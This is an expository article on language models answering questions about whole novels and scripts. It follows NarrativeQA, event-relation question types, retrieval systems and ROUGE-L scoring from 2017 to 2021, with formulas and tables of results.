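# Language Models and Long Narratives: Event Relations, Causal and Temporal Questions, and the Evidence from Book-Length Question Answering

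## What a question about a whole book asks of a language model

Book-length question answering means answering questions about a whole novel or film script, typically 50,000 words or more. Researchers use it to test how well a program can track who the characters are, what they do, and how one event leads to another. Programs were poor at this for years, even after they had matched people on questions about single paragraphs. Questions about how events are related, such as why a character did something, were among the hardest.

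A wrong answer about a novel can have several causes. The model may not have found the relevant pages, or it may have found them but failed to relate the events they describe. The length of the text may also have made it misread pages it could have understood on their own. A single score on a book-length test can't distinguish these causes, but comparing it with results on short passages partly can. In short-passage question answering, the question comes with a text of a paragraph or a few pages, so the model has little to search and length is unlikely to cause much trouble. A mistake there about why or when something happened is probably a mistake about the events themselves.

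### Tokens and the context window

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes pretraining as the process in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some models from around 2020 instead learned to restore words blanked out of the middle of a passage. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model a good deal of grammar and general knowledge. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular task, for example on questions with known answers.

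A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Both the text and the question have to fit in it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also counts the answer and any reasoning that the model writes before it.

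Early windows were small because long inputs took a lot of computation. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, in its basic form compares every token with every other, so ten times the text means a hundred times the comparisons. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) introduced the first large set of questions on full-length books and scripts in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*. They judged it infeasible to run the older neural networks then in use over a whole story, which could take hundreds of thousands of steps, one per token. In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021) still gave their answering models only 600 to 2,000 tokens per question, from books that averaged 62,000 words.

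### A paragraph and a novel

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the standard example of a short-passage test, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. For a paragraph on the weather, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A program has to find the words "falls under gravity" and work out that "under" marks a cause here and not a place. This causal question is easy because the cause and its effect are in the same sentence. Most questions in the test also don't require combining sentences. In a sample of 192 that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand, 13.6% required a reader to put several sentences together.

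The people who wrote the questions for NarrativeQA, the dataset of Kočiský and colleagues, worked from plot summaries and never saw the full texts, so a question can concern something that the story only implies. One asks how Oscar is related to Dana in the film *Ghostbusters II*. The summary says that Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script, a man called Frank makes faces at a baby in a buggy and tells Dana, "That's a good-looking kid you got there." A person can tell that the baby is Dana's, but a program looking for the word "son" won't find it there. Another question asks in what year Rogers, the narrator of *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, woke from his long sleep. He doesn't state the date directly. He says that he lived 29 years between 1898 and 1927 and "the other fifty-two since 2419", with a period of suspended animation in between, so the reader has to infer that he woke in 2419.

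The evidence for an answer can also be spread across distant parts of a book. Early in *Jacob's Ladder*, a film script about a soldier, an attacker drives a bayonet into Jacob's stomach. At the end, a doctor in a field hospital takes off his mask and announces, "He's gone." A model needs both scenes to answer a question about Jacob's fatal injury, because the script describes the wound in the first but doesn't establish that it was fatal until the second. This is a small example of global reasoning, which draws on many parts of a book instead of one passage.

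Many passages in a novel can also seem relevant to the same question. The main character appears on most pages, often with the same people in the same places, so a search for any of them returns much of the book. Mou and colleagues point out that passages about related characters and plots resemble one another more than Wikipedia articles do, which makes the right one harder to pick. Kočiský and colleagues found that even people had difficulty with the search when they did not already know the story.

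A reader of a short passage has to do none of this, even when the questions are about events. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the existing tests in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* and observed that those on event relations put the events close together, so a reader could always work out the relation from the text nearby. Such tests measure how well a program relates events, but largely remove the need to find evidence. They are useful for comparison, but on their own they are a poor guide to how a program would do with a novel.

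### Events and the links between them

"Event" has a narrow meaning in this field. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) define an event as "a specific occurrence involving participants", a definition that Mou and colleagues adopted. An event's trigger is the word that most clearly expresses the occurrence, usually a verb. Its arguments are the participants and attributes such as time and place. In "In 1927 she married William Gresser", the trigger is "married" and the arguments are "she", "William Gresser" and "1927". Nouns can also be triggers, like "attack" in "The attack killed 7".

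Under the guidelines, an argument counts only if it appears in the same sentence as its trigger. This rule is sensible for annotating news reports, but in novels the two are often far apart. A murder may occur in chapter two, and the murderer's name may not appear until chapter thirty. Sang and colleagues also note that people commonly use "event" to mean a whole scene or plotline. A whole scene contains dozens of events in the guidelines' narrower sense.

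An event relation is a link between two events, or between an event and a state such as being timid or angry. Three types of relation matter here, and Mou and colleagues give an example of each in their scheme of nine question types.

A causal relation holds when one event or state brings about another. "Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor?" is a question about Christopher Marlowe's play *The Jew of Malta*, and the reference answer is "He robbed him". (Who robbed whom is left for the reader to sort out, which will matter when it comes to scoring.)

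A temporal relation places one event before, after or during another. One question about Joseph Conrad's novel *Almayer's Folly* is what Almayer was doing when Mrs. Almayer snuck Nina away. He was drinking with the Dutch. For the purposes of this question, the two events only overlap, and neither caused the other.

In a nested relation, one event fills a role in another. One question about the same novel is "What did Dain vow to come back and help Almayer with?", and the answer is "Finding the gold mine". The vow is an event with the trigger "vow", and one of its arguments, the thing vowed, is also an event. Nesting can cause an error that the other two relations do not, because the inner event may never happen. A program that records "Dain helps Almayer find the mine" as something that happened has misread the sentence, even if it gets every name right.

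### Story order and narration order

A text may tell the events of a story in a different order from the one in which they happen. The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Time* separates "story time" from "discourse time" and, following the French theorist Gérard Genette, calls a flashback "analepsis". An example from the University of Tübingen is Virgil's *Aeneid*, which opens with a storm at sea and a landing at Carthage, then in Book 2 recounts the fall of Troy seven years earlier. A program that assumed events happen in the order they are told would wrongly place the storm before the fall of Troy.

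Short texts also narrate events out of order. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 English narrative passages to test event order. In 23.9% of the pairs where one event precedes another, the passage narrates the later event first. In their opening illustration, a passage mentions only near its end that an employer had shortlisted someone's application in July, and the reader must place that before an interview narrated much earlier. Some of the passages are deliberately non-linear, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the device is in fiction in general, but it does show that the device is ordinary. The median passage has 241 words, so a correction arrives within a few lines. In a novel, it can arrive three hundred pages later, after the reader has settled on a different timeline.

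Causal questions also require a model to work out the order of events, since a cause cannot come after its effect but a book can narrate the effect first. Detective stories depend on this reversal, showing the body early and revealing the motive at the end.

### Retrieving passages or reading the whole book

When a book is too long for a language model's context window, a retrieve-and-read system can show the model only part of it. A ranker scores the book's passages for relevance to the question, and a reader, usually a language model, answers from the highest-scoring passages alone. Mou and colleagues split each book into 200-token passages, a little over 300 for an average book. They gave the top three to most of their readers and the top ten to one design that could handle more, so each reader received only about 1% to 3% of the story.

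The question about Jacob's injury shows where this can go wrong. Its distinctive words are "fatal", "injury" and "death", but none of them appear in the bayonet scene or the hospital scene as Kočiský and colleagues excerpt them. Both scenes share the name Jacob with the question, but that doesn't narrow the search in a script about Jacob. A ranker that compares meanings instead of exact words should do better, but it still has to pick both scenes out of hundreds. A reader that receives only one of them will be missing either the wound or the death.

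Long-context reading needs no ranker, because the whole book goes into the context window along with the question. The systems of 2021 couldn't do this, but it is now routine. Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model, has a window of 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 500 pages, so a million tokens hold about 2,500 pages, or several novels.

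With long-context reading, no passage can go missing before the model sees it. But the model must still find the few sentences it needs among 130,000 tokens, and the length of the input may itself cause errors. Mistakes are also harder to diagnose. In a retrieve-and-read system, an investigator can check whether the passages the ranker chose included the evidence, but long-context reading leaves no record of which passages the model relied on.

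### Scoring an answer in free words

Marking is simple when the right answer is a stretch of the supplied paragraph. Book questions call for answers in free words, and fewer than a third of the reference answers in NarrativeQA appear word for word in the stories. For years the usual measure was ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), devised for judging summaries against human-written ones. It rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let the reference answer $X$ have $m$ words and the program's answer $Y$ have $n$ words. Then

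$$R=\frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m},\qquad P=\frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n},\qquad F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

where $LCS(X,Y)$ is the length of that subsequence. $R$ is recall, the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. $P$ is precision, the share of the answer that comes from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the weight between them, and $\beta=1$ gives the balanced score $2RP/(R+P)$. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

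In the Barabas example, the reference is "He robbed him", which has three words. If a program answers "The governor robbed him of his money", which has seven, the longest common subsequence is "robbed him". Precision is then 2/7, recall is 2/3, and the balanced score is 0.40, although the answer is right and clearer than the reference. The wrong answer "He thanked him" scores higher. It shares two words with the reference, "He … him", so precision and recall are both 2/3 and the score is 0.67. "Robbery", which is also right, scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

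Taking word order into account gives some protection against rewarding wrong answers about who did what to whom, but not enough. In an example from Lin, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim, scores 0.5. Lin presents this as a success for the measure because the better sentence scores higher. That is reasonable for ranking summaries, but 0.5 is a generous mark for an answer that reverses who killed whom.

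More recent studies often use a second language model, called the judge, to mark answers. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the program's answer, and tells it to decide whether the two answers agree in meaning. It returns a verdict or a grade. A competent judge accepts the answer about the governor and his theft and rejects "He thanked him". Unlike word-counting, a judge may let an invented detail pass because the answer reads well, and different judges, or the same judge with a different prompt, may disagree. Using a judge also doesn't fix a bad reference answer, because every program's answer is still marked against it.

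## 2017 to 2021: NarrativeQA and the first pretrained systems that read books

By 2017, programs could answer many questions about a paragraph, but often through shortcuts such as picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question or guessing the name that came up most often. Kočiský and colleagues, at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, built NarrativeQA so that these shortcuts would fail. They reviewed eight earlier tests and found them either too small or too easy to answer this way. In one built from CNN and Daily Mail articles, a program fills in a name missing from a summary of a news story, and the story usually has only a few names to choose from.

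Kočiský and colleagues suspected that the problem came largely from how people wrote the questions. People who write questions while looking at a paragraph tend to ask about one sentence in it. Writing questions from whole novels would have taken far too long, so they had people work from plot summaries. One sentence of a summary can cover several chapters, and a question about it may need evidence from all of them.

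### Collecting the questions

The books came from Project Gutenberg, which distributes out-of-copyright works, and the film scripts came from various websites. Kočiský and colleagues matched each story by title with a plot summary on Wikipedia. People then checked the matches, since matching by title can easily pair a novel with the summary of its film adaptation.

Paid workers each wrote ten questions and answers from a single summary. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. They had to avoid yes/no questions and questions about the author or the actors, and the website stopped them from copying text. Other workers then judged whether each question could be answered from the summary and, if it could, wrote a second reference answer. They rejected only 2.3% of the questions, and some faulty ones got through. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test that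 reuses part of the dataset, corrected questions whose main character it could not find in the supplied text.

NarrativeQA has 46,765 questions on 1,567 stories (the paper's tables add up to 1,572), about half of them books and half scripts. The average story has around 60,000 tokens and the longest 430,000. Answers average fewer than five tokens. About 38% of the training questions begin with "what", 23% with "who" and 10% with "why". Fewer than 2% begin with "when", but that figure undercounts questions about time. In a sample of 300 questions, about 15% asked for something connected with an event, or something that happened before, during or after it.

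Kočiský and colleagues used 1,102 stories for training, 115 for validation (choosing between versions of a system), and 355 for the final test. No story is in more than one group, so a system can't learn the plots of the test stories from the training questions.

### The summary setting and the full-story setting

Researchers can use the same questions in two settings. In the summary setting, a system answers from the plot summary, which averages about 650 tokens. In the full-story setting, it answers from the book or script, which is roughly ninety times as long, without using the summary.

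Length is only part of the difference. The questions came from the summaries, so the summaries contain the relevant facts, often in similar words. About 44% of the reference answers appear word for word in the summary, compared with about 30% in the story. The writer of a summary has also already understood the plot. The summary of *Ghostbusters II*, for example, states that Oscar is Dana's son, which a reader of the script has to infer.

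A score labelled "NarrativeQA" can therefore refer to answering questions from either the full text or only a summary. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, uses only the NarrativeQA summaries, so a high score there is little evidence that a model can read novels.

### Early scores, as programs overtook people on SQuAD

NarrativeQA came out in December 2017, shortly before programs overtook people on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. SQuAD's main score, F1, balances precision and recall over shared words, much as ROUGE-L does, but ignores word order. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported an F1 of 51.0 for their own program and 86.8 for people. In January 2018, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) reported the first machine scores above SQuAD's human benchmark. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual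 Report* (2021), programs also passed the human F1 score, by then listed as 91.2, that September. A month later, *BERT* (2018), by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, introduced an early pretrained language model of the same name, which scored 93.2.

These scores came from a narrow task. Full Fact pointed out that the exact answer is always somewhere in the paragraph, and one of the test's creators conceded that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

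On full stories, by contrast, the best neural program that Kočiský and colleagues tried scored 14.03 ROUGE-L. Another program, which received only the question, scored 13.15 because it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like. Reading parts of the book added less than a point. Giving the better program twenty passages instead of one raised its score only from 11.94 to 14.02.

BiDAF is a program that answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. A version with pretrained word representations scored 85.8 on SQuAD, while a simplified version without them scored 36.30 on NarrativeQA's summaries and 6.22 on its full stories. The simplification and the free wording of NarrativeQA's answers, which a program that can only copy will often miss, probably explain some of the fall from 85.8. But both NarrativeQA scores come from the same simplified design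 and the same questions, and the score fell by about five-sixths when the text changed from summary to story.

People scored 57.02 on ROUGE-L, which Kočiský and colleagues calculated by scoring one worker's answer against another's. Both workers had read only the summary, so the score doesn't measure how well people answer after reading a novel. It shows how low ROUGE-L can be for two people who probably both know the answer. Programs also had an advantage, since they could match either of two reference answers while people had only one to match. A program's score of 57 would not mean that it had matched human performance, and a score of 29 is better than it looks beside the scores in the 90s on SQuAD.

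### From question to answer in the 2021 system

Progress over the next three years was slow. By 2019 the best published score on full stories was 17.67, from a system by Yi Tay and colleagues. That year Frermann's *Extractive NarrativeQA with Heuristic Pre-Training* used BERT and extra training data drawn from the summaries, but reached only 15.15. *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books* (Mou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) raised the score to 24.28 by combining a trained ranker with reader models that could write their own answers. Mostly the same team built the more elaborate system of 2021.

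The models in that system date from 2018 to 2020, and newer models have long since outperformed them. Researchers now use giving a long-context model the whole story as a simple baseline, as in *ComoRAG* (2025), *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) and *Storyline Trees* (2026). The 2021 scores are still useful because the system has separate parts, and changing one at a time shows where it went wrong.

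Mou and colleagues first used BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, to score each 200-token passage of the book against the question. A common version of it, without the correction for passage length (which hardly matters here because the passages are equally long), is

$$\text{score}(Q,C)=\sum_{w\in Q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_w\,(k+1)}{f_w+k}$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ the passage, $N$ the number of passages in the book, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, and $f_w$ the number of times $w$ occurs in this passage. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rewards repetition, but less and less each time, at a rate that depends on the constant $k$, usually a little over 1.

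BM25 matches words without regard to meaning, so a second model, the trained ranker, reordered its 32 best passages. This ranker was a version of BERT that took the question and one passage together and estimated how likely the passage was to contain evidence for the answer. The reader model then wrote the answer from the highest-ranked passages.

### Training a ranker without labelled evidence

A ranker normally learns from questions paired with the right passages. NarrativeQA has no such pairs, because people wrote its questions without consulting the books. Mou and colleagues tried three ways of making substitute labels.

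Distant supervision, which they took over from their 2020 paper, uses the reference answers in the training data as a clue. They ran BM25 once with the question and once with the question and answer together. Passages that came up in both searches were candidates for positive examples, and the remaining passages for negative ones. A filter then removed the doubtful cases. For each passage $C$ and answer $A$, it found the stretch of text $S$, as long as the answer, that best matched it:

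$$m(C,A)=\max_{S\subset C,\;|S|=|A|}\text{ROUGE-L}(S,A)$$

Positive examples needed an $m$ above 0.7 and negative examples an $m$ below 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. These labels are only guesses, because a passage can contain the answer "France" and have nothing to do with where Millicent went to boarding school.

The inverse cloze task needs no questions or answers. It takes one sentence out of a passage and treats it as if it were a question, with the rest of the passage as its evidence. The ranker learns to pick out the right remainder $b$ for the removed sentence $q$ from a set of candidates $B$, by maximising

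$$P(b\mid q)=\frac{\exp s(b,q)}{\sum_{b'\in B}\exp s(b',q)}$$

where $s$ is the ranker's relevance score. Random sentences made poor questions, since nobody could tell which page of a novel "Today is sunny" came from. Mou and colleagues therefore chose the sentence in each passage whose words were most characteristic of that particular book. They took the wrong candidates from the same book, picking the 500 passages most similar to the sentence in their vocabulary. The ranker had to practise on the kind of near-duplicates that make books difficult.

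Hard EM uses the reader to label passages for training the ranker. The reader first trains on the passages that the ranker currently ranks highest. Mou and colleagues then check which passages make the reader most likely to produce the true answer, label those as positive, and retrain the ranker on them. The cycle can repeat, though one or two rounds are usually enough.

They measured the rankers by answer coverage, the share of validation questions whose answer appears word for word in the top five passages. The table shows coverage and the ROUGE-L score that a BART reader, described below, achieved with each ranker.

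| Ranker | Answer coverage, top five passages (%) | Reader's ROUGE-L (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 18.99 | 23.16 |
| Distant supervision | 24.26 | 23.39 |
| Distant supervision and hard EM | 22.45 | 24.31 |
| Distant supervision and inverse cloze | 24.83 | 25.83 |

Mou and colleagues chose the combination in the last row as their best ranker. Because hard EM lowered coverage, they concluded that it did not help, but the reader scored higher with it than with distant supervision alone. Distant supervision raised coverage by more than five points over BM25 but barely raised the reader's score. Adding the inverse cloze task barely changed coverage but raised the reader's score by over two points. The reader used only the top three passages, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, coverage seems to be a poor guide to whether a passage helps. Distant supervision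 trains the ranker to find passages containing the answer's words, so it may improve coverage without finding much more evidence.

### What prereading and Fusion-in-Decoder add

The reader was BART, a language model pretrained to restore damaged text. Its encoder converts the input into a numerical form, and its decoder uses this to write an answer one token at a time. With the best ranker, BART scored 25.83 on the validation questions, against 22.22 for GPT-2 and 20.57 for T5, although the T5 model was fairly small. A BERT reader that could only copy from the passages scored about 15.

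Prereading was an extra round of pretraining on novels and scripts. Mou and colleagues took random passages from the training stories, blanked out 15% of the tokens in short runs, and had BART restore them without being told how long each run was. None of this text came from the test stories, so prereading could teach BART how fiction and scripts tend to read, but not what happens in those stories. It added about a point to the validation score. Training only the decoder this way gave a similar gain, which suggests that prereading improved how BART wrote its answers more than how it processed the passages.

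Fusion-in-Decoder lets a model read more passages with a reasonable amount of computation. Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave proposed it for answering questions from Wikipedia in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and only the decoder uses all the passages at once. Encoding ten 200-token passages as a single input would take 4 million token-to-token comparisons in each layer, while encoding them separately takes only 400,000. However, the encoder can't use one passage to interpret another. If a "he" in one passage refers to someone named in the next, only the decoder can make the connection.

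With this design, Mou and colleagues could give the reader ten passages instead of three. The validation score rose by 2.8 points when BM25 chose the passages, but by only 0.4 when the trained ranker chose them. Their explanation is that Fusion-in-Decoder partly acts as a ranker, because the decoder can ignore passages that don't help. A good ranker has already filtered out many of those passages.

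### What the scores attribute to retrieval

The test scores of Mou and colleagues run from a reader with no text to a reader with the plot summary.

| What the reader received with the question | Test ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.83 |
| Passages chosen by BM25 | 24.47 |
| Passages chosen by the best ranker | 26.95 |
| The same, with prereading and Fusion-in-Decoder | 29.21 |
| Passages found with the help of the true answer | 39.32 |
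| The plot summary | 66.9 |

More than half of the best system's score was available without the book. A fine-tuned BART can answer a "who" question with a name and a "why" question with a short phrase, and ROUGE-L gives credit for matching common words like "he" and "the". BART may also have retained some information about famous stories from pretraining. Using the book's text added 12.4 points, of which about 7.6 came from simple keyword search, 2.5 from the trained ranker and 2.3 from the improved reader.

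Mou and colleagues reported a gain of 6.8 points over the best published result, but they compared against their own 2020 system using GPT-2, which scored 22.36. The 2020 paper also reported 24.28 with a BART reader, so the gain over the best earlier score was closer to five points.

The score of 39.32 comes from an oracle test, in which the system gets information it could never have in practice. Here, BM25 searched with the true answer as well as the question. Only the choice of passages changed, and the score rose by 10.1 points, which is good evidence that the ranker was missing useful passages. The gain doesn't show exactly how much of the error comes from retrieval, because this test can overstate or understate that amount.

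The oracle can make the reading model look better than it is. When the answer is "Tuberculosis", the search brings up any page that mentions tuberculosis, and the model only has to pick out an illness and copy it, even though the page may have nothing to do with the character in the question. The oracle can also miss the evidence. The reference answer for Jacob's fatal injury in *Jacob's Ladder* is "A bayonete [sic] stabbing to his gut", while the script has "bayonet" and "stomach", so adding the answer to the search would hardly help BM25 find the scene. Mou and colleagues similarly take the modest oracle score as a sign of the limits of text matching.

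With the oracle's passages, the improvements to the reader made no visible difference either. In the 2020 paper, Mou and colleagues gave a plain BART reader passages found the same way, and it scored 39.41. Prereading and Fusion-in-Decoder apparently improved the reader's answers more when the passages were poor than when they were good.

The largest gap, 27.6 points, is between the oracle's passages and the summary, and failures of understanding are not the only cause. Retrieval must still account for some of it, since the oracle misses evidence. Some comes from the summary stating things that the story only implies, and some comes from wording alone. Kočiský and colleagues calculated that a program that always copied the stretch of text best matching the reference answer would score 59.92 from the summaries and 49.94 from the full stories, even though a story offers far more text to copy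 from. A system that writes its own answers depends less on the source's wording, but it too can match a reference more easily when the source uses the same words.

The gap can't reflect difficulty with long inputs, because the BART reader received slightly less text from the book (three passages totaling 600 tokens) than from the summary (about 650 tokens). It scored 26.95 with the book passages and 66.9 with the summary. In these early systems, the length of a novel hurt performance during retrieval, before the reader ran, by making the evidence hard to find.

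Improvement on summaries also brought little improvement on full books. Between the 2020 and 2021 papers, the BART reader's score rose from 58.76 to 66.9 in the summary setting, while its full-story score with BM25 went from 24.15 to 24.47. The 66.9 is higher than the human score of 57.02 only under a more generous scoring rule, and even when given the summary, the reader did worse on questions whose answers were events, so the score doesn't show that reading was a solved problem.

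### Why the right passage is hard to find

Mou and colleagues argue that retrieval fails in books because authors write in varied styles, the same characters and kinds of scene recur, and judging whether a passage is relevant can require understanding the story. Of these problems, recurrence is the most specific to long narratives, and the BM25 formula shows how it affects search.

Suppose a novel has 310 passages and the hero's name occurs in 200 of them. The name then has a weight of about 0.44, while a word that occurs in only two passages has a weight of about 4.8. The name of a minor historical figure would be the most useful word in a search of Wikipedia, where few articles contain it, but it is nearly useless in a search of a novel about that person. The search then depends on the other words in the question, which come from the summary and may not occur in the relevant scenes, as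 with Jacob's fatal injury.

BERT gave the ranker little advantage here, although a pretrained language model should be able to recognize relevant passages that are worded differently from the question. When Mou and colleagues replaced it with older neural networks in 2020, answer coverage fell by less than a point. They note that BERT had brought much bigger gains in searches of large collections such as Wikipedia. One likely reason for the difference is that distant supervision takes its training examples from keyword searches, so the ranker has few chances to learn that a scene can be the right one even if it contains none of the question's words.

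The best ranker did well given the passages it had to choose from. Its top five passages contain the answer word for word for only 24.83% of the questions, but BM25's top 32, the only passages available to the ranker, contain it for just 30.81%. The ranker therefore kept about four-fifths of the answers it could have kept. Even when the search used the true answer, the figure for the top five was only 35.75%, because most NarrativeQA answers do not appear word for word in the book. The difference between 30.81% and 35.75% shows that for at least about one question in twenty, the book contained the exact answer but BM25's 32 passages did not.

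Selecting ten passages instead of three raised coverage from 22.12% to 27.15% with the best ranker and from 15.75% to 24.08% with BM25. BM25 gained more because it often ranked passages that belonged at the top a little further down. This fits with the larger gain from Fusion-in-Decoder when BM25 selected the passages.

Having people read the passages is a better way to tell whether they contain evidence. Angelidis, Frermann and colleagues (2019) did this in *BookQA* for "who" questions about the books in NarrativeQA. Their keyword search retrieved 20 short passages per question, 100 sentences in all, and these mentioned the right character for 69.7% of the questions. But when paid workers examined the text for 100 questions, they found full evidence for the answer in only 27 cases, partial evidence in 47 and none in 26.

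Because main characters appear constantly, guessing the most frequent character also works surprisingly well. The best system of Angelidis and colleagues named the right character 18.7% of the time, while always naming the book's most frequent character would have been right 15.7% of the time. They repeatedly found that the questions their system got wrong depended on something the author had left unsaid, such as the order of events. "Who did Marriat talk to after the big fight?" is difficult for a search even if both scenes name everyone present, because the conversation may not mention the fight.

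The 2020 system made a similar mistake when asked how Carl makes his house fly in the film *Up*. It answered that he "uses a parachute to climb up the side of the dirigible", but the reference answer is that he ties thousands of helium balloons to the house. The system seems to have drawn on a different scene in which Carl is in the air.

Changes of name cause the opposite problem, because a search for one name misses pages that use another. Both problems have persisted since 2021. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) reviewed 13 faulty answers from a new book-search system and attributed 8 to passages from the wrong part of the book. The system also lost track of the horse in *Black Beauty*, who is called Darkie, Black Auster, Jack and Old Crony at different times.

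## 2021: A thousand questions sorted by the events they ask about

An overall score on NarrativeQA covers both questions like "How old is Conan?" and questions about why a character did something. To find out which kinds their system got wrong, Mou and colleagues had people sort 1,000 question-answer pairs. The results are the main evidence that questions about event relations were among the hardest for the pretrained models of 2021.

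Mou and colleagues objected that existing schemes for sorting questions concentrate on people, places and things and neglect events. The most common scheme sorts by the question word and the word after it, such as "how many". Others sort by the kind of reasoning or outside knowledge that a question requires. When Kočiský and colleagues built the dataset, they sorted 300 questions, mostly by the kind of answer each one called for, and found that 31% asked for a person and 9% for a reason. Sorting by answer hides the events a question depends on. The earlier question about who Marriat talked to after the big fight asks for a person, but answering it requires putting two events in order.

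### Semantic units and question types

The new scheme starts from semantic units, the basic components of a story that a question or answer can mention. A concept is a named person, place or thing, an ordinary noun phrase, or an expression with a special meaning in one book. An event is either described ("He helped Will escape") or named ("the trip to Nettleton"). An attribute is a state such as being timid, a number, a longer description, or a feature of the book itself, such as its theme. Every answer had to fit exactly one kind of unit. A question asks for either a unit or a relation between two units, which gives nine question types.

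| Question type | Example | Answer | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between concepts | What is the name of Mortimer Treginnis' sister? | Brenda | 110 |
| Attribute of a concept | How old is Conan? | Around forty | 120 |
| Event argument (concept) | Where was Armitage discovered alive? | Italy | 283 |
| Event argument (attribute) | Where does Lady Dedlock believe Esther to be when the story starts? | Dead | 34 |
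| Event trigger | What does Conan do to the Pictish village? | Sets it on fire | 18 |
| Causal relation | Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor? | He robbed him | 126 |
| Temporal relation | What was Almayer doing when Mrs. Almayer snuck Nina away? | Drinking with the Dutch | 126 |
| Nested relation | What did Dain vow to help Almayer with? | Finding the gold mine | 154 |
| Book attribute | Where did most of the story occur? | London | 29 |

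About 34% of the questions ask for a component of an event, meaning an argument or the trigger, and 41% ask about an event relation. Only 23% belong to the two concept types, which Mou and colleagues say dominate other question-answering datasets.

The 41% depends partly on a labelling rule. The five annotators often found that a question fitted two types. The question about Almayer, for instance, asks for an event, but also for what happened at the same time as another event. The guidelines told annotators to use the relation label if a question about an event component also required understanding a relation between events. Mou and colleagues reasoned that the relation matters more for finding the answer. That is sensible, but a different rule would have moved some of these questions into the event-component types.

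The boundary between nested relations and event arguments is also unclear. A question counts as nested if it asks for an argument of an event and that argument is itself an event or an attribute. The type "event argument (attribute)" also covers arguments that are attributes, so the question about Lady Dedlock seems to fit both definitions. Many "how" questions also count as nested because one event is the manner of another, as when Christopher atones for his sin by helping Will escape.

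Mou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, to predict each question's type from its wording, and it was right 70.2% of the time. It labelled 34 of the 283 event-argument (concept) questions as nested, and 35 of the 154 nested questions as event-argument (concept). Unlike the model, the annotators could read the answers, which gave them an advantage, but Mou and colleagues concluded that the priority rule had also caused labelling errors here. They recommended defining nested relations more clearly.

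To check the labels, two annotators each labelled the same 150 questions. They chose the same question type 88.0% of the time. Mou and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Since $P_e$ can't be negative, $\kappa$ can't be higher than $P_o$. But the printed kappa is 89.9% and the observed agreement is 88.0%, which would require a chance agreement of about −19%, so the two figures can't both be right for the same labels. If 88.0% is correct and the 150 questions had the same mix of types as the full sample, chance agreement would be about 16% and kappa about 86%. That is still high, so the error is little reason to distrust the labels.

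### Scores by question type

The next table shows ROUGE-L scores for the best system, which uses a BART reader, and for a version that uses the copying BERT reader instead. The ranker's score measures how close the best-matching stretch of text in its top five passages comes to the reference answer.

| Question type | BART reader | BERT reader | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between concepts | 40.48 | 24.46 | 63.76 |
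| Attribute of a concept | 34.09 | 21.69 | 56.73 |
| Event argument (concept) | 27.35 | 15.73 | 62.15 |
| Event argument (attribute) | 25.88 | 10.57 | 49.23 |
| Event trigger | 29.63 | 9.28 | 37.56 |
| Causal relation | 22.86 | 10.39 | 38.47 |
| Temporal relation | 28.01 | 15.57 | 49.20 |
| Nested relation | 23.02 | 8.44 | 48.93 |
| Book attribute | 23.11 | 25.71 | 54.60 |

Mou and colleagues concluded that all three event relations were challenging and that causal relations were the most difficult. The three lowest-scoring types, causal, nested and book-attribute questions, are within a quarter of a point of one another, which is too close to support the second claim, and there are only 29 book-attribute questions. With the BERT reader, nested questions score lowest and book-attribute questions highest.

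The study gives no margins of error for these scores, but a rough estimate is possible. The standard error of an average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual scores and $n$ is the number of questions. Individual ROUGE-L scores run from 0 to 100 and many short answers score 0, so 30 is a plausible guess for $s$. The standard error is then about 2.7 points for causal questions, 2.4 for nested questions and 5.6 for book attributes.

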